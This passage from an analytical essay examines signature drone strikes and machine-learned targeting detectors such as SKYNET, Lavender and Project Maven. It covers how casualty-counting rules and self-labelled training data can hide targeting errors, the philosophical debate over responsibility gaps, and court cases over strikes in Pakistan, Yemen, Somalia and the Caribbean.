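An attacker can discover a bad signature after a strike by finding out who died. Two counting rules, both known mainly from anonymous officials, would make that discovery much less likely.

The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants "unless there is explicit intelligence posthumously proving them innocent". When Type Investigations asked whether Obama considered such men legitimate targets, a White House spokesman gave no specific answer but said that the government acted lawfully and took extraordinary care. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence disavowed such a rule in 2016. Holder quotes an intelligence source who told The Intercept that officials recorded a dead man as an "enemy killed in action" if nothing showed that he was a civilian.

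Under both rules, the dead count as combatants unless evidence shows they were civilians. Women and young children can be recognised as civilians by their appearance, but a thirty-year-old farmer can't. At Uruzgan the helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that women were present. If the vehicles had carried only men, the military might well have recorded a successful attack on insurgents. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan told Type Investigations that, apart from collateral damage, it had never targeted and killed a military-age male whom it later found not to be an insurgent. That could be true even if the force had killed civilian men in this way, as long as nobody investigated who they were.

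Prisoners give a rough idea of what a better check might find, because a prisoner can explain himself and his neighbours can vouch for him, so at least some mistakes come to light. Gareth Porter calculated from US military data that special forces within days released more than 80 per cent of the alleged Taliban they captured in raids, and eventually released about 90 per cent. The share of civilians among people killed in raids may have been lower, since the military may have released some real insurgents for lack of evidence, and those who died may have been more likely to fight back.

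The effect of the counting rule is easy to calculate. If *p* is the true share of fighters among the dead and *r* is the share of dead civilians whom someone later clears, then

recorded precision = 1 − (1 − *p*)*r*.

Suppose the attacker kills all 357 men with the signature in the invented valley, and later evidence clears 5 per cent of the civilians, or about 15 men. The record will list 342 militants and 15 civilians, a precision of 96 per cent, when the true figure is 17 per cent. Civilians would make up about 4 per cent of the recorded dead, within the range ODNI published for American strikes. ODNI's figures may still be right, but a low official count of civilian deaths isn't enough to show that a signature worked.

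### How the labels could confirm the proxy

If an agency used such records to train a detector, the error would carry over into the detector. Suppose the agency has files on 100 properly identified fighters, 60 of whom have the signature. It then adds the 342 dead men it recorded as militants, all of whom had the signature, because that is why it attacked them. The signature now appears in 402 of 442 files, or 91 per cent, up from 60 per cent.

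A detector trained on the enlarged file would rely more on the signature and less on whatever distinguished the other 40 fighters. The next round of strikes would then hit more people with the signature and add them to the file. The agency could break the cycle by marking unidentified dead as "unknown" and leaving them out of the training data.

No published evidence shows that a military has trained a detector on its own strike records, although SKYNET and Lavender were both trained on labels of doubtful quality. People can use the same circular reasoning without a computer. While the Predator crew at Uruzgan was looking for weapons and not finding them, the sensor operator recalled a strike a few weeks earlier. He said the crew in that strike had watched a group for hours without seeing a rifle, but pictures of the bodies showed all sorts of weapons. He took this as support for the idea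 that armed men hide their guns. Many Afghan civilians own guns, so the weapons didn't establish that the earlier victims were insurgents, yet the strike had become a reason to suspect the next group.

Using reviewers' judgments as labels may not solve the problem. In classification experiments unrelated to war, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. If analysts learn from a detector in this way, their approval of its results is not a fully independent check.

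### Airwars on Project Maven in Somalia

Outside groups can check strikes without relying on the attacker's labels. One such group, Airwars, draws heavily on local media and social media in Somalia, where the United States has fought the Islamist group al-Shabaab since 2007. By February 2020 it had counted between 71 and 139 civilian deaths from American attacks there, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020), while the US military had counted two.

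In November 2026 Airwars used its records to ask whether artificial intelligence had made the strikes safer. Project Maven, which used computer vision to find people and vehicles in drone footage, reportedly arrived at a base in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compared the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

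| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19 of the 79 deaths. The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. About nine of the earlier strikes and just over 30 of the later ones reportedly harmed civilians, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly a quarter of the time.

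The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when Donald Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and so lifted Obama's near-certainty standard there. His administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and it used contractors more. The looser rules were in force for about the last eight months before Maven arrived and for the whole period after. They could explain the extra strikes, the extra deaths or both.

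A fair test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it, and Shabibi concedes that drawing significant conclusions about its role is "nigh impossible". The Intercept published the study under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which is accurate about the timing, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI caused the rise.

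The study is more useful as evidence against the opposite claim. Palantir, which makes the software that combines Maven's data, told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. If Maven had greatly reduced the danger of each strike, some sign of it might have appeared in these figures, but none did. The looser rules could still have masked a modest benefit.

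A case from Syria shows why better detection may not help much. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat says he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection was no evidence about the people inside.

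Official reviews of strikes in Somalia have had the same limitation. The Intercept (2023) published a Pentagon investigation of a 2018 drone strike that killed a woman and a child. The investigators acknowledged the deaths but found that the attackers had followed standard operating procedures.

Outside records can sometimes lead to a correction. In August 2026, after Airwars had documented the American bombing campaign in Yemen strike by strike, the Pentagon accepted in a report that two attacks in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). In Somalia, there is now less official information to compare with outside records. DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*, reports that US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 air strikes there by 3 December 2026. In 2025, the command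 stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm.

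## Who is morally responsible when the proxy was wrong

The Pentagon said that the attackers who killed a woman and a child in Somalia in 2018 had followed standard procedures. If following those procedures led them to strike the wrong people, the question is whether those who wrote the procedures and those who approved them are morally responsible for the deaths. Philosophers have debated a similar question for more than twenty years, mostly about machines that learn.

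### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. With ordinary products, the operating instructions settle who has control. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The instructions no longer settle this when a machine keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

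The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), applied the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks whom to put on trial. Put together, the two papers give this argument:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody bears responsibility for the deaths it typically causes.
2. A person is responsible for a death only if he had enough control over it.
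3. When a machine learns and picks its own targets, neither its programmers nor the commander who sends it has enough control.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use the machine.

Matthias accepts the second and third premises but not the conclusion. He thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, and wants morality and law to adapt. Sparrow defends the first premise as a minimal form of respect, since an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. To support the third, he compares the machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough that his commander doesn't control him but too immature to be fully responsible. He defends the fourth by arguing that punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer.

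Sparrow concedes that if the makers of a weapon disclose that it may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever deploys it anyway. He also concedes that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the barrage is responsible for shells that go astray. But he thinks a version of the responsibility problem also arises when a person makes the final decision while relying on a computer to identify the target. An officer approving names from a list like Lavender's is in roughly that position.

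*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) is a recent example of the gap argument. It traces a harm to causes across a system's design, data, training, testing and use, and concludes that "no single link in the chain" can rightly be blamed.

### Replies to the gap argument

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that a machine either is a moral agent or isn't. If it is, it is responsible for what it does and may also have rights. If it isn't, the people involved are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what they were contributing to and could have done otherwise. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was a true accident, morally no different from an unforeseeable equipment failure. Robillard says there is no middle ground between agent and non-agent, but Sparrow's child soldier is meant to be an example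 of it.

That dispute doesn't arise for signatures, because nobody thinks a list of traits is an agent. A random forest that scores phones has no aims of its own either. If a bad signature leaves a gap in responsibility, the gap must come from how people divide the work and the knowledge.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, challenges the premise about control more directly. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. He doesn't control whether it hits a particular truck, since in very similar circumstances it might have hit another. But he does control whether there is any risk of it bombing someone, because without his order there would be none. Himmelreich compares him to a killer who exposes two victims to a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which one dies, but nobody would excuse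 him for that reason. Himmelreich acknowledges that control is only part of what makes someone responsible, and he leaves open how the argument changes when a whole organisation makes the decision.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, is more confident about organisations. He argues that any gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", and cites the naval rule that a captain answers for a negligent collision even if she was asleep. The rule is a good way to make captains run careful ships, but it doesn't show that the sleeping captain deserves as much blame as an officer who had been watching the other ship approach.

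Alternatively, the group may be responsible even if none of its members is. Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, examined group agency and the military-industrial complex. In a later paper, Taylor concluded that collective responsibility would do little to fill the responsibility gap, since the available models either don't fit the cases or don't solve the problems caused by missing responsibility. Wood (2024) replied that at least one person will almost always be obviously responsible for deciding to deploy a weapon and for what follows. That is probably true, but the person who made the decision may have known much less about the weapon than the people who built it.

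### The argument applied to signatures

The replies suggest an argument that a bad signature leaves no gap:

1. Someone chose the signature.
2. Someone knew how often it was wrong, or could have measured it.
3. Someone set the cut-off, or otherwise decided how strong a match was enough.
4. Someone ordered the strike.
5. Each of these people could have acted differently, and is responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what their part would lead to.

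For the strikes in Pakistan, some of these people are known, including the advisers who relaxed the rules in 2008 and Barack Obama, who let the practice continue. The premises about what people knew or should have known are harder to defend.

An officer could object that every attack carries a known risk of killing civilians, and that the law permits some of those deaths. If knowing the risk were enough to make him guilty, nobody could fight a war without doing wrong.

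This objection treats two ways of killing a civilian as the same. In the first, a bomb aimed at a fighter also kills his neighbour, a side effect the attacker may have expected and weighed against the military advantage of killing the fighter. In the second, the attacker aims at the neighbour because he mistakes him for a fighter. There is then no advantage to weigh, because the advantage depended on the man being a fighter. Attacks with a known rate of bystander deaths may therefore still be justified, but a known rate of mistaken targets is the share of attacks whose justification was false.

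Misidentifying targets can kill fewer civilians than collateral damage does. Suppose one army kills 100 fighters and a bystander with each, while another attacks 100 men from a list that is 90 per cent right and kills nobody else. The first army kills 100 civilians and the second kills ten. But the first can reduce its toll by using smaller bombs or waiting until the fighter is alone, and it can call off strikes whose military gain doesn't justify the civilian deaths. The second has to find out more about the men on its list. If it attacks without doing so, it is in doubt about whether it may attack each man at all. In Adil Ahmad Haque's view, no military gain can justify attacking a man without a reasonable belief that he is a target.

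The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) seems to miss this difference in an otherwise persuasive defence of autonomous weapons. He argues that people control such weapons through the limits they set beforehand, such as the area, the hours and the target parameters. In his example, a commander knows that an anti-tank weapon cannot tell tanks from bulldozers, so he deploys it at night, when few bulldozers should be about, and it hits one anyway. Wood compares him to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians may be inside. Wood is right that both men control their weapons, which answers Matthias. But the soldier is attacking enemies he knows are in the building, so a civilian there would die as a side effect, whereas the bulldozer driver is the weapon's only target.

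Sparrow's artillery comparison has the same weakness because, unlike a stray shell, the missiles at Datta Khel hit the gathering they were aimed at.

An error rate also has different implications for a drone crew and for the official who approves the signature. If the rate is 10 per cent, a crew carrying out one strike has a one in ten chance of aiming at a civilian. An official who approves the signature for 50 strikes on individuals can be almost certain that some will be aimed at civilians, because the chance that all 50 are right is about half of one per cent (if the errors are independent). Matthias dismisses such statistics, arguing that a figure for how many lifts work well doesn't help to settle responsibility because it can't guarantee against error. That is a reasonable objection for a single lift ride, but the official is deciding about the whole series of strikes, and the rate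 predicts the result of a series quite well.

### Relying on someone else's approval

Several people contribute to a strike, and they are in a position to find out different things.

| Part played | What the person can usually find out | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the signature | Whether civilians also show these traits | Picks a trait that most of the neighbours share |
| Builds the detector | What the training labels mean and how the test worked | Hides or plays down a flaw |
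| Approves it and sets the cut-off | What share of the people above the cut-off are fighters | Doesn't ask, or accepts too many errors |
| Carries out the strike | What is visible at the time | Ignores signs that the people are civilians |

The engineer, the commander and the crew can each truthfully say that someone else approved the attack. The engineer only ranked people, the commander trusted the engineers and lawyers, and the crew received an authorised target.

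Responsibility for a strike can depend on the order and rules of approval. Suppose two reviewers decide in turn, and the strike needs only one of them to consent. If the first consents, the second can't stop it. The first couldn't have been sure of stopping it either, because the second might have consented. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines a procedure as having a gap when no participant is "counterfactually" responsible, roughly meaning that none of them could have prevented the result. Requiring both approvals removes the gap, because either reviewer could then prevent the strike. Even under the looser rule, the first reviewer can hardly excuse his consent by saying that the second might have consented anyway, and whoever adopted the rule could have chosen a stricter one.

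Relying on a colleague is reasonable if the colleague claims to have checked the thing in question. A crew can reasonably trust military lawyers on whether a signature is lawful. But a commander who knows that a reviewer checked only a man's sex can't treat the reviewer's approval as evidence that the man is a fighter. When nobody's job includes asking how often the signature is wrong, the fault lies mainly with whoever organised the approvals.

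When many people share the work behind a strike, the blame can still seem too small for the harm. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) discusses a ferry disaster in which the official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts identified no individual who was seriously enough at fault. Signature strikes could produce the same result if a dozen people each made a small, understandable mistake. Each would bear some responsibility, so there would be no responsibility gap in the strict sense, but a dead man's family might reasonably feel that a dozen mild reprimands were an inadequate response to his death.

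Secrecy is a better excuse for the people who carry out the strike. A pilot who doesn't know how analysts chose the target, and has no authority to ask, can't be expected to know the signature's error rate. But whoever decided to keep that information from him either knew the rate or chose not to learn it.

Blame is harder to assign when no one had all the relevant knowledge. With a list like Lavender's, the checkers might know how many names passed their check, and the data team might know how many of those people had no fighting role, without anyone combining the two figures. At Minab, an analyst's record of the school reportedly never reached the people who developed the targets. In such cases, the person with the authority to ask both teams bears the most responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who supervise automated systems, recommends designing oversight so that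 supervisors have the knowledge and causal influence that moral responsibility requires.

Filler worries that leaders may prefer not to have that knowledge. He describes layers of software, confidence scores and formal checks as a "moral car wash" that lets leaders feel a killing was technically authorised rather than something they decided.

### Blame, explanation and repair

"Who is responsible?" can mean who deserves blame, who must explain what happened, or who must make up for the harm, and the answers can differ. Himmelreich describes a mountain rescue commander who orders a risky rescue in which the injured climber and one of the rangers die. She may have done nothing wrong, but she still has to explain why she took the risk, and perhaps apologise.

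Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why it happened. "He matched the signature" is only part of an answer, because the relatives can still ask why anyone thought those traits showed he was a fighter. The pilot probably can't tell them, but the officials who approved a written signature can. With a learned signature, perhaps nobody can say which traits produced the score. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, therefore argues that AI leaves a gap in accountability, though not in blame. He finds another gap in "active" responsibility, the duty to prevent harm.

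Computer records can help, since they may show more reliably than an officer's memory what information a system used. Filler points out that such traceability is not the same as accountability. Even when a log shows how the farmer got his score, a person still has to explain why that score was enough to kill him.

The duty to repair depends least on fault. In an example by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He does nothing wrong but still owes the owner compensation. Similarly, a state that kills a farmer through a reasonable mistake owes his family something, even if no individual deserves blame. The family may have no way to claim it. Peter Asaro, who studies autonomous weapons, told the Future of Life Institute that a person wrongly targeted by such a system has "no real legal recourse".

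Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. That could work for explanation and repair, since a general can promise to answer questions and a government can promise to pay. It works less well for blame, because volunteering for it doesn't make someone guilty of an error she could not have foreseen.

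### Four kinds of signature

How well the no-gap argument works depends on the signature. In each of the following invented cases, a strike kills a farmer who did match the signature used.

The case for blaming officials is strongest when they approved a written signature, such as armed men travelling by truck in a certain district, because they could read it and ask who else would match it. Anyone from the district could have told them that farmers there carry guns, so they didn't need a statistical test to find out. They therefore deserve most of the blame. The crew deserves less, as long as it reported honestly and saw no sign that the target was a civilian.

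Suppose the army used a learned signature, and a properly checked sample showed that 90 per cent of the people above the cut-off were fighters. Nobody can say exactly what the signature is, which Matthias would count as a serious loss of control. He discusses a similar system for detecting lung cancer, whose designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. He thinks the designers aren't responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the system's limits beforehand. In the army's case, responsibility then passes to the commander, as Sparrow concedes, so there is no gap. The commander doesn't know why the farmer scored 85, but he knows from the measured error rate that about one in ten of the people he is approving is a civilian. That gives him a reason to refuse, so measuring the error makes his responsibility clearer without reducing it.

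Engineers who report a precision of 90 per cent remain responsible for any flaws the figure does not show. If they know that the people they count as "fighters" include firefighters, reporting the figure does not pass responsibility for that flaw to the commander. The figure applies only to conditions like those of the test. Filler describes software that learns in cities which behaviour is hostile and is then used in the countryside, where the same behaviour is ordinary. The software works as designed, and he blames the person who relied on its certification without considering the new setting.

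In the third case, the army never measured the learned signature's error rate, so the argument depends on the claim that someone could and should have measured it. That claim is usually fair, because a rough check takes little work. If 10 per cent of the names on a list are wrong, investigating 30 names picked at random will turn up at least one mistake about 96 per cent of the time. If a commander has no means of finding out who 30 of these people really are, he also has no means of checking the man he is about to kill, and the missing measurement is a reason not to use the score for killing.

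He could also object that nobody measures the error rate of human analysts or written signatures. This is a better objection, and it means that those should be tested too. But an outsider can at least read a written signature and see that it fits half the people in the valley, while a learned signature may be possible to judge only by its results. Filler adds that refusing a tool that would spare civilians can also be wrong, but a commander can't know that a detector would spare civilians until someone has tested it.

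Using a detector whose accuracy no one has measured to choose people to kill therefore seems to be a fault in itself, whatever the outcome. Suppose two commanders each use such a detector, and one detector turns out to be right about 99 per cent of the people it marks while the other is right about half. Both commanders took the same gamble with other people's lives and deserve similar blame, although the one with the less accurate detector has many more families to answer to and compensate. Using such a detector only to decide whom analysts should investigate would not be a fault of this kind, if the analysts then looked for independent evidence.

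The argument is weakest in the fourth case, where the detector retrains itself on strikes it has labelled successful, so its errors can become training data. Suppose engineers measured its precision at 90 per cent and each weekly update lowers this by 2 per cent of its current value. After six months, the precision would be about 53 per cent. The signature that matched the farmer didn't exist when the officials gave their approval, so nobody chose it, and nobody knows its error rate.

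Wood doesn't claim that his argument covers this case. He assumes that the weapon doesn't learn in the field, and thinks that weapons that do are probably ones nobody should deploy.

Even so, people decided that the detector would retrain itself and what would count as a success. They are like a drunk driver, who may be unable to avoid a collision but could have avoided driving. Blame can be traced back to an earlier choice only if the danger was foreseeable at the time. Here it was, at least in outline, because a system that grades its own results can learn to repeat its mistakes. The designers could not have foreseen the particular pattern that led to the farmer's death, but they could have required a fresh test after every update.

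Blame becomes harder to assign as time passes and people change jobs. A commander who takes over the detector after two years of retraining did not choose its signature, labels or cut-off, and may not know that the detector has changed. She can still stop the updates and have 30 names investigated before she approves another strike.

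## What courts, inquiries and criminal law have done

A commander who uses an untested detector to choose whom to kill can deserve blame without being guilty of a crime. The war crime that best fits a strike on civilians requires intent, but the people who approve a signature usually intend to kill fighters.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are not taking part in hostilities. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or knows that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges read as virtual certainty. Under article 32, a mistake of fact is an excuse if it negates the required state of mind. An officer who kills a farmer in the honest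 belief that he is a fighter did not intend to attack a civilian, so he is not guilty of this crime. (The United States, Israel and Pakistan have not joined the court, though it can try their nationals for crimes on a member's territory.)

The German authorities had to judge a mistake of this kind after Colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, in September 2009. The targets were two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. Infrared video showed dozens of people around them, and an informant said they were all insurgents. Many were villagers who had come for free fuel, and the strike killed perhaps 100 people. The federal prosecutor closed the case in 2010, mainly because Klein had been convinced that no civilians were there. Abdul Hanan, who lost two sons, complained to the European Court of Human Rights. The court ruled in 2021 that Germany had investigated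 adequately, without having to decide whether standing near a hijacked tanker at night is good evidence that someone is a fighter.

American commanders reached a similar result after a gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz in October 2015, killing 42 people. The crew's coordinates pointed to an open field, so they fired on a nearby building that seemed to fit the target's description. General Joseph Votel said that people typically reserve the term "war crime" for intentional acts. The military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody. It had also gone no further than reprimands over the Uruzgan strike, and it later punished no one over the Kabul strike.

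The Yugoslavia tribunal set a lower standard of intent in its judgment on Stanislav Galić, whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. Protocol I forbids "wilfully" attacking civilians, and the judges held that this covers recklessness but not negligence. A reckless attacker knows that his target may well be a civilian and fires anyway. The judges also found that Galić had meant to terrorise the city, so his conviction did not depend on recklessness.

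The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin objected in *Targeting and the Concept of Intent* (2013) that treating risk-taking as a kind of intent blurs the line between attacking civilians and endangering them by attacking something else. The problem is serious because almost any commander fighting in a town knowingly risks civilian deaths. States have not created a separate crime of recklessly choosing the wrong person as a target, which would avoid most of this problem because it would not cover harm to bystanders.

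Lawyers also disagree about whether a mistake has to be reasonable. On the wording of Article 32, an honest mistake can be an excuse even if it is unreasonable. Under the Galić test, which requires a reasonable belief, an unreasonable mistake is no excuse. American courts martial accept any honest mistake for crimes that require a specific intent, but for most others the mistake must also be reasonable.

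Suppose a commander in the invented valley knows only that the signature has a false alarm rate of 3 per cent. He might make the common mistake of thinking that 97 per cent of the men it flags are fighters, when the true figure is 17 per cent. If his mistake is honest, he probably has a defence under the Rome Statute. He would be more likely to be convicted under Galić, because a reasonable officer would ask someone who understood the figures before ordering 357 deaths.

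Now suppose he knows that the precision is 17 per cent, so about five in every six men he attacks will be civilians. He can still say of any one man that he hoped to kill a fighter and was not virtually certain that the man was a civilian. But if he attacks all 357 men, he is practically certain to kill civilians. A prosecutor could argue that he therefore intended to, and the defence would reply that each attack is a separate act with its own victim. No international court appears to have settled this. The case is much easier to prove under the Galić test, because nobody could reasonably believe that a man is a combatant when the odds are five to one against it.

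A recklessness standard would be less effective against the use of a list that is 90 per cent right. Each man on the list is probably a fighter, so a commander could reasonably believe that any one of them is, and judges would probably acquit the commander under either reading. Both readings also give commanders some reason not to measure the error rate, since someone who never learns it has not knowingly accepted it. The judges in Galić partly removed this incentive by also asking what an attacker should have known.

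Some wrongly chosen criteria rest on a mistake about the law. If a commander wrongly thinks a man is a fighter because he is carrying a rifle, the commander has made a mistake of fact. If the commander knows that the man only sells petrol to an armed group but thinks this makes him a lawful target, he has made a mistake of law, which is not usually an excuse under article 32. The criteria for the boat strikes, which include "affiliates", could easily lead to the second mistake. However, the Justice Department has told the military in a secret memo that the strikes are lawful. Isacson and Walsh consider the memo's arguments spurious but concede that it will be harder to hold the people who followed the orders accountable because of it.

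Command responsibility adds little here. Under article 28, a commander answers for his troops' crimes if he knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. But a crew that honestly trusts a bad signature commits no crime, so its commander has no crime to prevent or punish. A prosecutor would have to directly charge whoever approved the signature. In November 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, partly for failing as superiors to prevent or punish intentional attacks on civilians in Gaza. The judges found enough material for only two incidents, and they did not mention Lavender in their public summary.

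A state may owe reparation even if no individual committed a crime, because it must repair the harm caused by any breach of its international obligations. These include the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets. Approving a signature that most people in the area share plausibly breaches that duty, even if the officers acted in good faith. But states have traditionally owed reparation to one another rather than to victims, so a victim's family usually depends on its own government to make the claim.

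### The lawsuits

The Datta Khel strike led to two cases. Noor Khan, whose father Malik Daud Khan was killed while presiding over the jirga, asked English judges to declare that British officials who passed on locations for American strikes could be accessories to murder. The Court of Appeal refused in 2014 because it would have had to judge the conduct of another state. In Pakistan, the Peshawar High Court ruled for the families in 2013. It called the drone strikes war crimes and told the government to stop them, by force if necessary, but they continued. Because the court condemned the whole campaign, it had no reason to examine how the CIA had chosen the jirga as a target.

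Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whom SKYNET had flagged, and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American who reported from rebel-held Syria, sued the US government in 2017. Kareem had survived five strikes in 2016 that he believed were American. Both men said they were on a kill list and asked to challenge it. In 2018 the judge, Rosemary Collyer, dismissed Zaidan's claims for lack of standing, because being on the NSA's list did not show that the government meant to kill him. She let Kareem continue, holding that a citizen could ask for due process before his government killed him. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege over whether it had targeted him, and in 2019 she dismissed his case too. In January 2021 an appeals court ruled that Kareem had never had standing, because he had not plausibly shown that the missiles were American and aimed at him.

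These rulings leave people at risk from signature strikes even less able to sue than Kareem, who could at least claim that his name was on a list. Someone who merely fits a pattern is not on any list until an analyst notices him, and he can't know what the pattern is.

The family of Salem bin Ali Jaber, a Yemeni cleric who had preached against al-Qaeda, sued over the American missile strike that killed him in August 2012. Three men had come to his village and asked to speak to him, and his relative Waleed, a policeman, had gone with him for protection. The strike killed all five. The family suspected that it was a signature strike aimed at the three visitors, and asked only for a declaration that the killings were unlawful. In 2017 a US appeals court dismissed the case as a political question, meaning one that the constitution leaves to the president and Congress. The court followed its earlier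 ruling on the 1998 cruise missile attack on a Sudanese medicine factory, in which it had refused to examine whether the government's reasons for the attack were true. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the 2017 decision, called congressional oversight "a joke" in a separate opinion.

Relatives also sued in Germany, because signals for American drones pass through the US air base at Ramstein. In 2019 judges in Münster ordered the German government to do more to ensure that strikes using the base were lawful, but a higher court reversed the ruling the next year. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint in July 2025. It accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. It did not find such a danger in Yemen.

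That test suits a wrongly chosen signature quite well, since a bad criterion produces the same mistake repeatedly. The German judges came closer to the issue than the American ones and considered how the United States distinguishes lawful targets from civilians. But they asked only whether the American criteria were legally tenable, and gave the German government considerable room to judge that. They did not have to determine how many of the people who met the criteria were fighters.

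### Burnley v. United States

The most important pending case concerns Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, the two Trinidadians who died in the boat strike of 14 October 2025. Joseph's mother, Lenore Burnley, and Samaroo's sister, Sallycar Korasingh, sued in Boston in January 2026 with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups. Their main claim is under the Death on the High Seas Act, which covers deaths caused by a "wrongful act, neglect, or default". This gives the relatives less to prove than a war crimes prosecutor would have. They may not need to show that anyone meant to kill a civilian, although they do call the deaths murder.

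The Center Square's *U.S. seeks dismissal of lawsuit over deadly boat strikes* (2026) noted that the government's reply did not address whether the killings were lawful. The U.S. government's *United States' Memorandum in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026) argues first that the women sued in the wrong place. The law they rely on lets people sue the government where they live or where the ship concerned is, and neither woman lives in the United States. On this argument, they can't sue anywhere in the country. The government also says that only the official representative of a dead person's estate may bring such a claim, and that the case would draw the court into military and diplomatic questions and could involve state secrets.

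According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Burnley can't represent her son's estate until a Trinidadian court declares him dead. Her lawyers applied in February, but the court has postponed the hearing four times, most recently to 17 July, and summoned the police and coast guard to report on his disappearance. The US government announced that it had killed six men on a boat but has not publicly identified them, so Joseph's family has to establish by other means that he was one of them.

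The families amended their complaint in June to try to overcome the venue problem. They cite a 1974 appeals ruling that lets foreigners living abroad sue in any district, and they invoke a second law, on damage caused by public vessels. That law explicitly lets people abroad sue in any district if their own country would let Americans do the same. To use it, the families argue that the drone belonged to a naval ship and took off from it. The launch site therefore matters, but the government has kept it secret. A White House official said that most of the drones came from ships, while Isacson and Walsh cite a report that others fly from El Salvador and Puerto Rico.

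The allegations were still undecided as of 2 December 2026, according to the Grenada Chronicle's *More Than A Year Of U.S. Boat Strikes* (2026). Just Security's *Can the U.S. Government Be Sued for Wrongful Death* names sovereign immunity and the political question doctrine, which ended the bin Ali Jaber case, as the main obstacles. If the families get past both, they could win without a ruling on the targeting criteria, because their first argument is that there is no war. A judge who agreed would not need to decide whether being an "affiliate" makes someone a lawful target.

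ABC News' *Fishermen from Ecuador sue Trump administration over boat strike* (2026) reports that a group of Ecuadorian fishermen sued in November 2026 over an attack on their vessel. They say US forces mistook them for smugglers and abducted them. Unlike most victims, they can testify about what they were doing. The family of Alejandro Carranza, the Colombian fisherman, has complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Families of Trinidadian men killed in US boat strike demand accountability* (2026). Isacson and Walsh point out that bodies like the commission can establish what happened but can't make the United States pay or punish anyone.

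### What the judges decided

| Case | Result | Main ground | Did judges assess the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peshawar High Court, 2013 | Families won | The whole campaign was unlawful | No |
| Noor Khan, 2014 | Refused | Would mean judging another state | No |
| Bin Ali Jaber, 2017 | Dismissed | Political question | No |
| Zaidan, 2018 | Dismissed | No standing | No |
| Kareem, 2021 | Dismissed | No standing | No |
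| Ramstein, 2025 | Rejected | No serious danger of systematic violations | Only whether it was legally tenable |
| Burnley | Pending | Government disputes venue and standing | Not yet |

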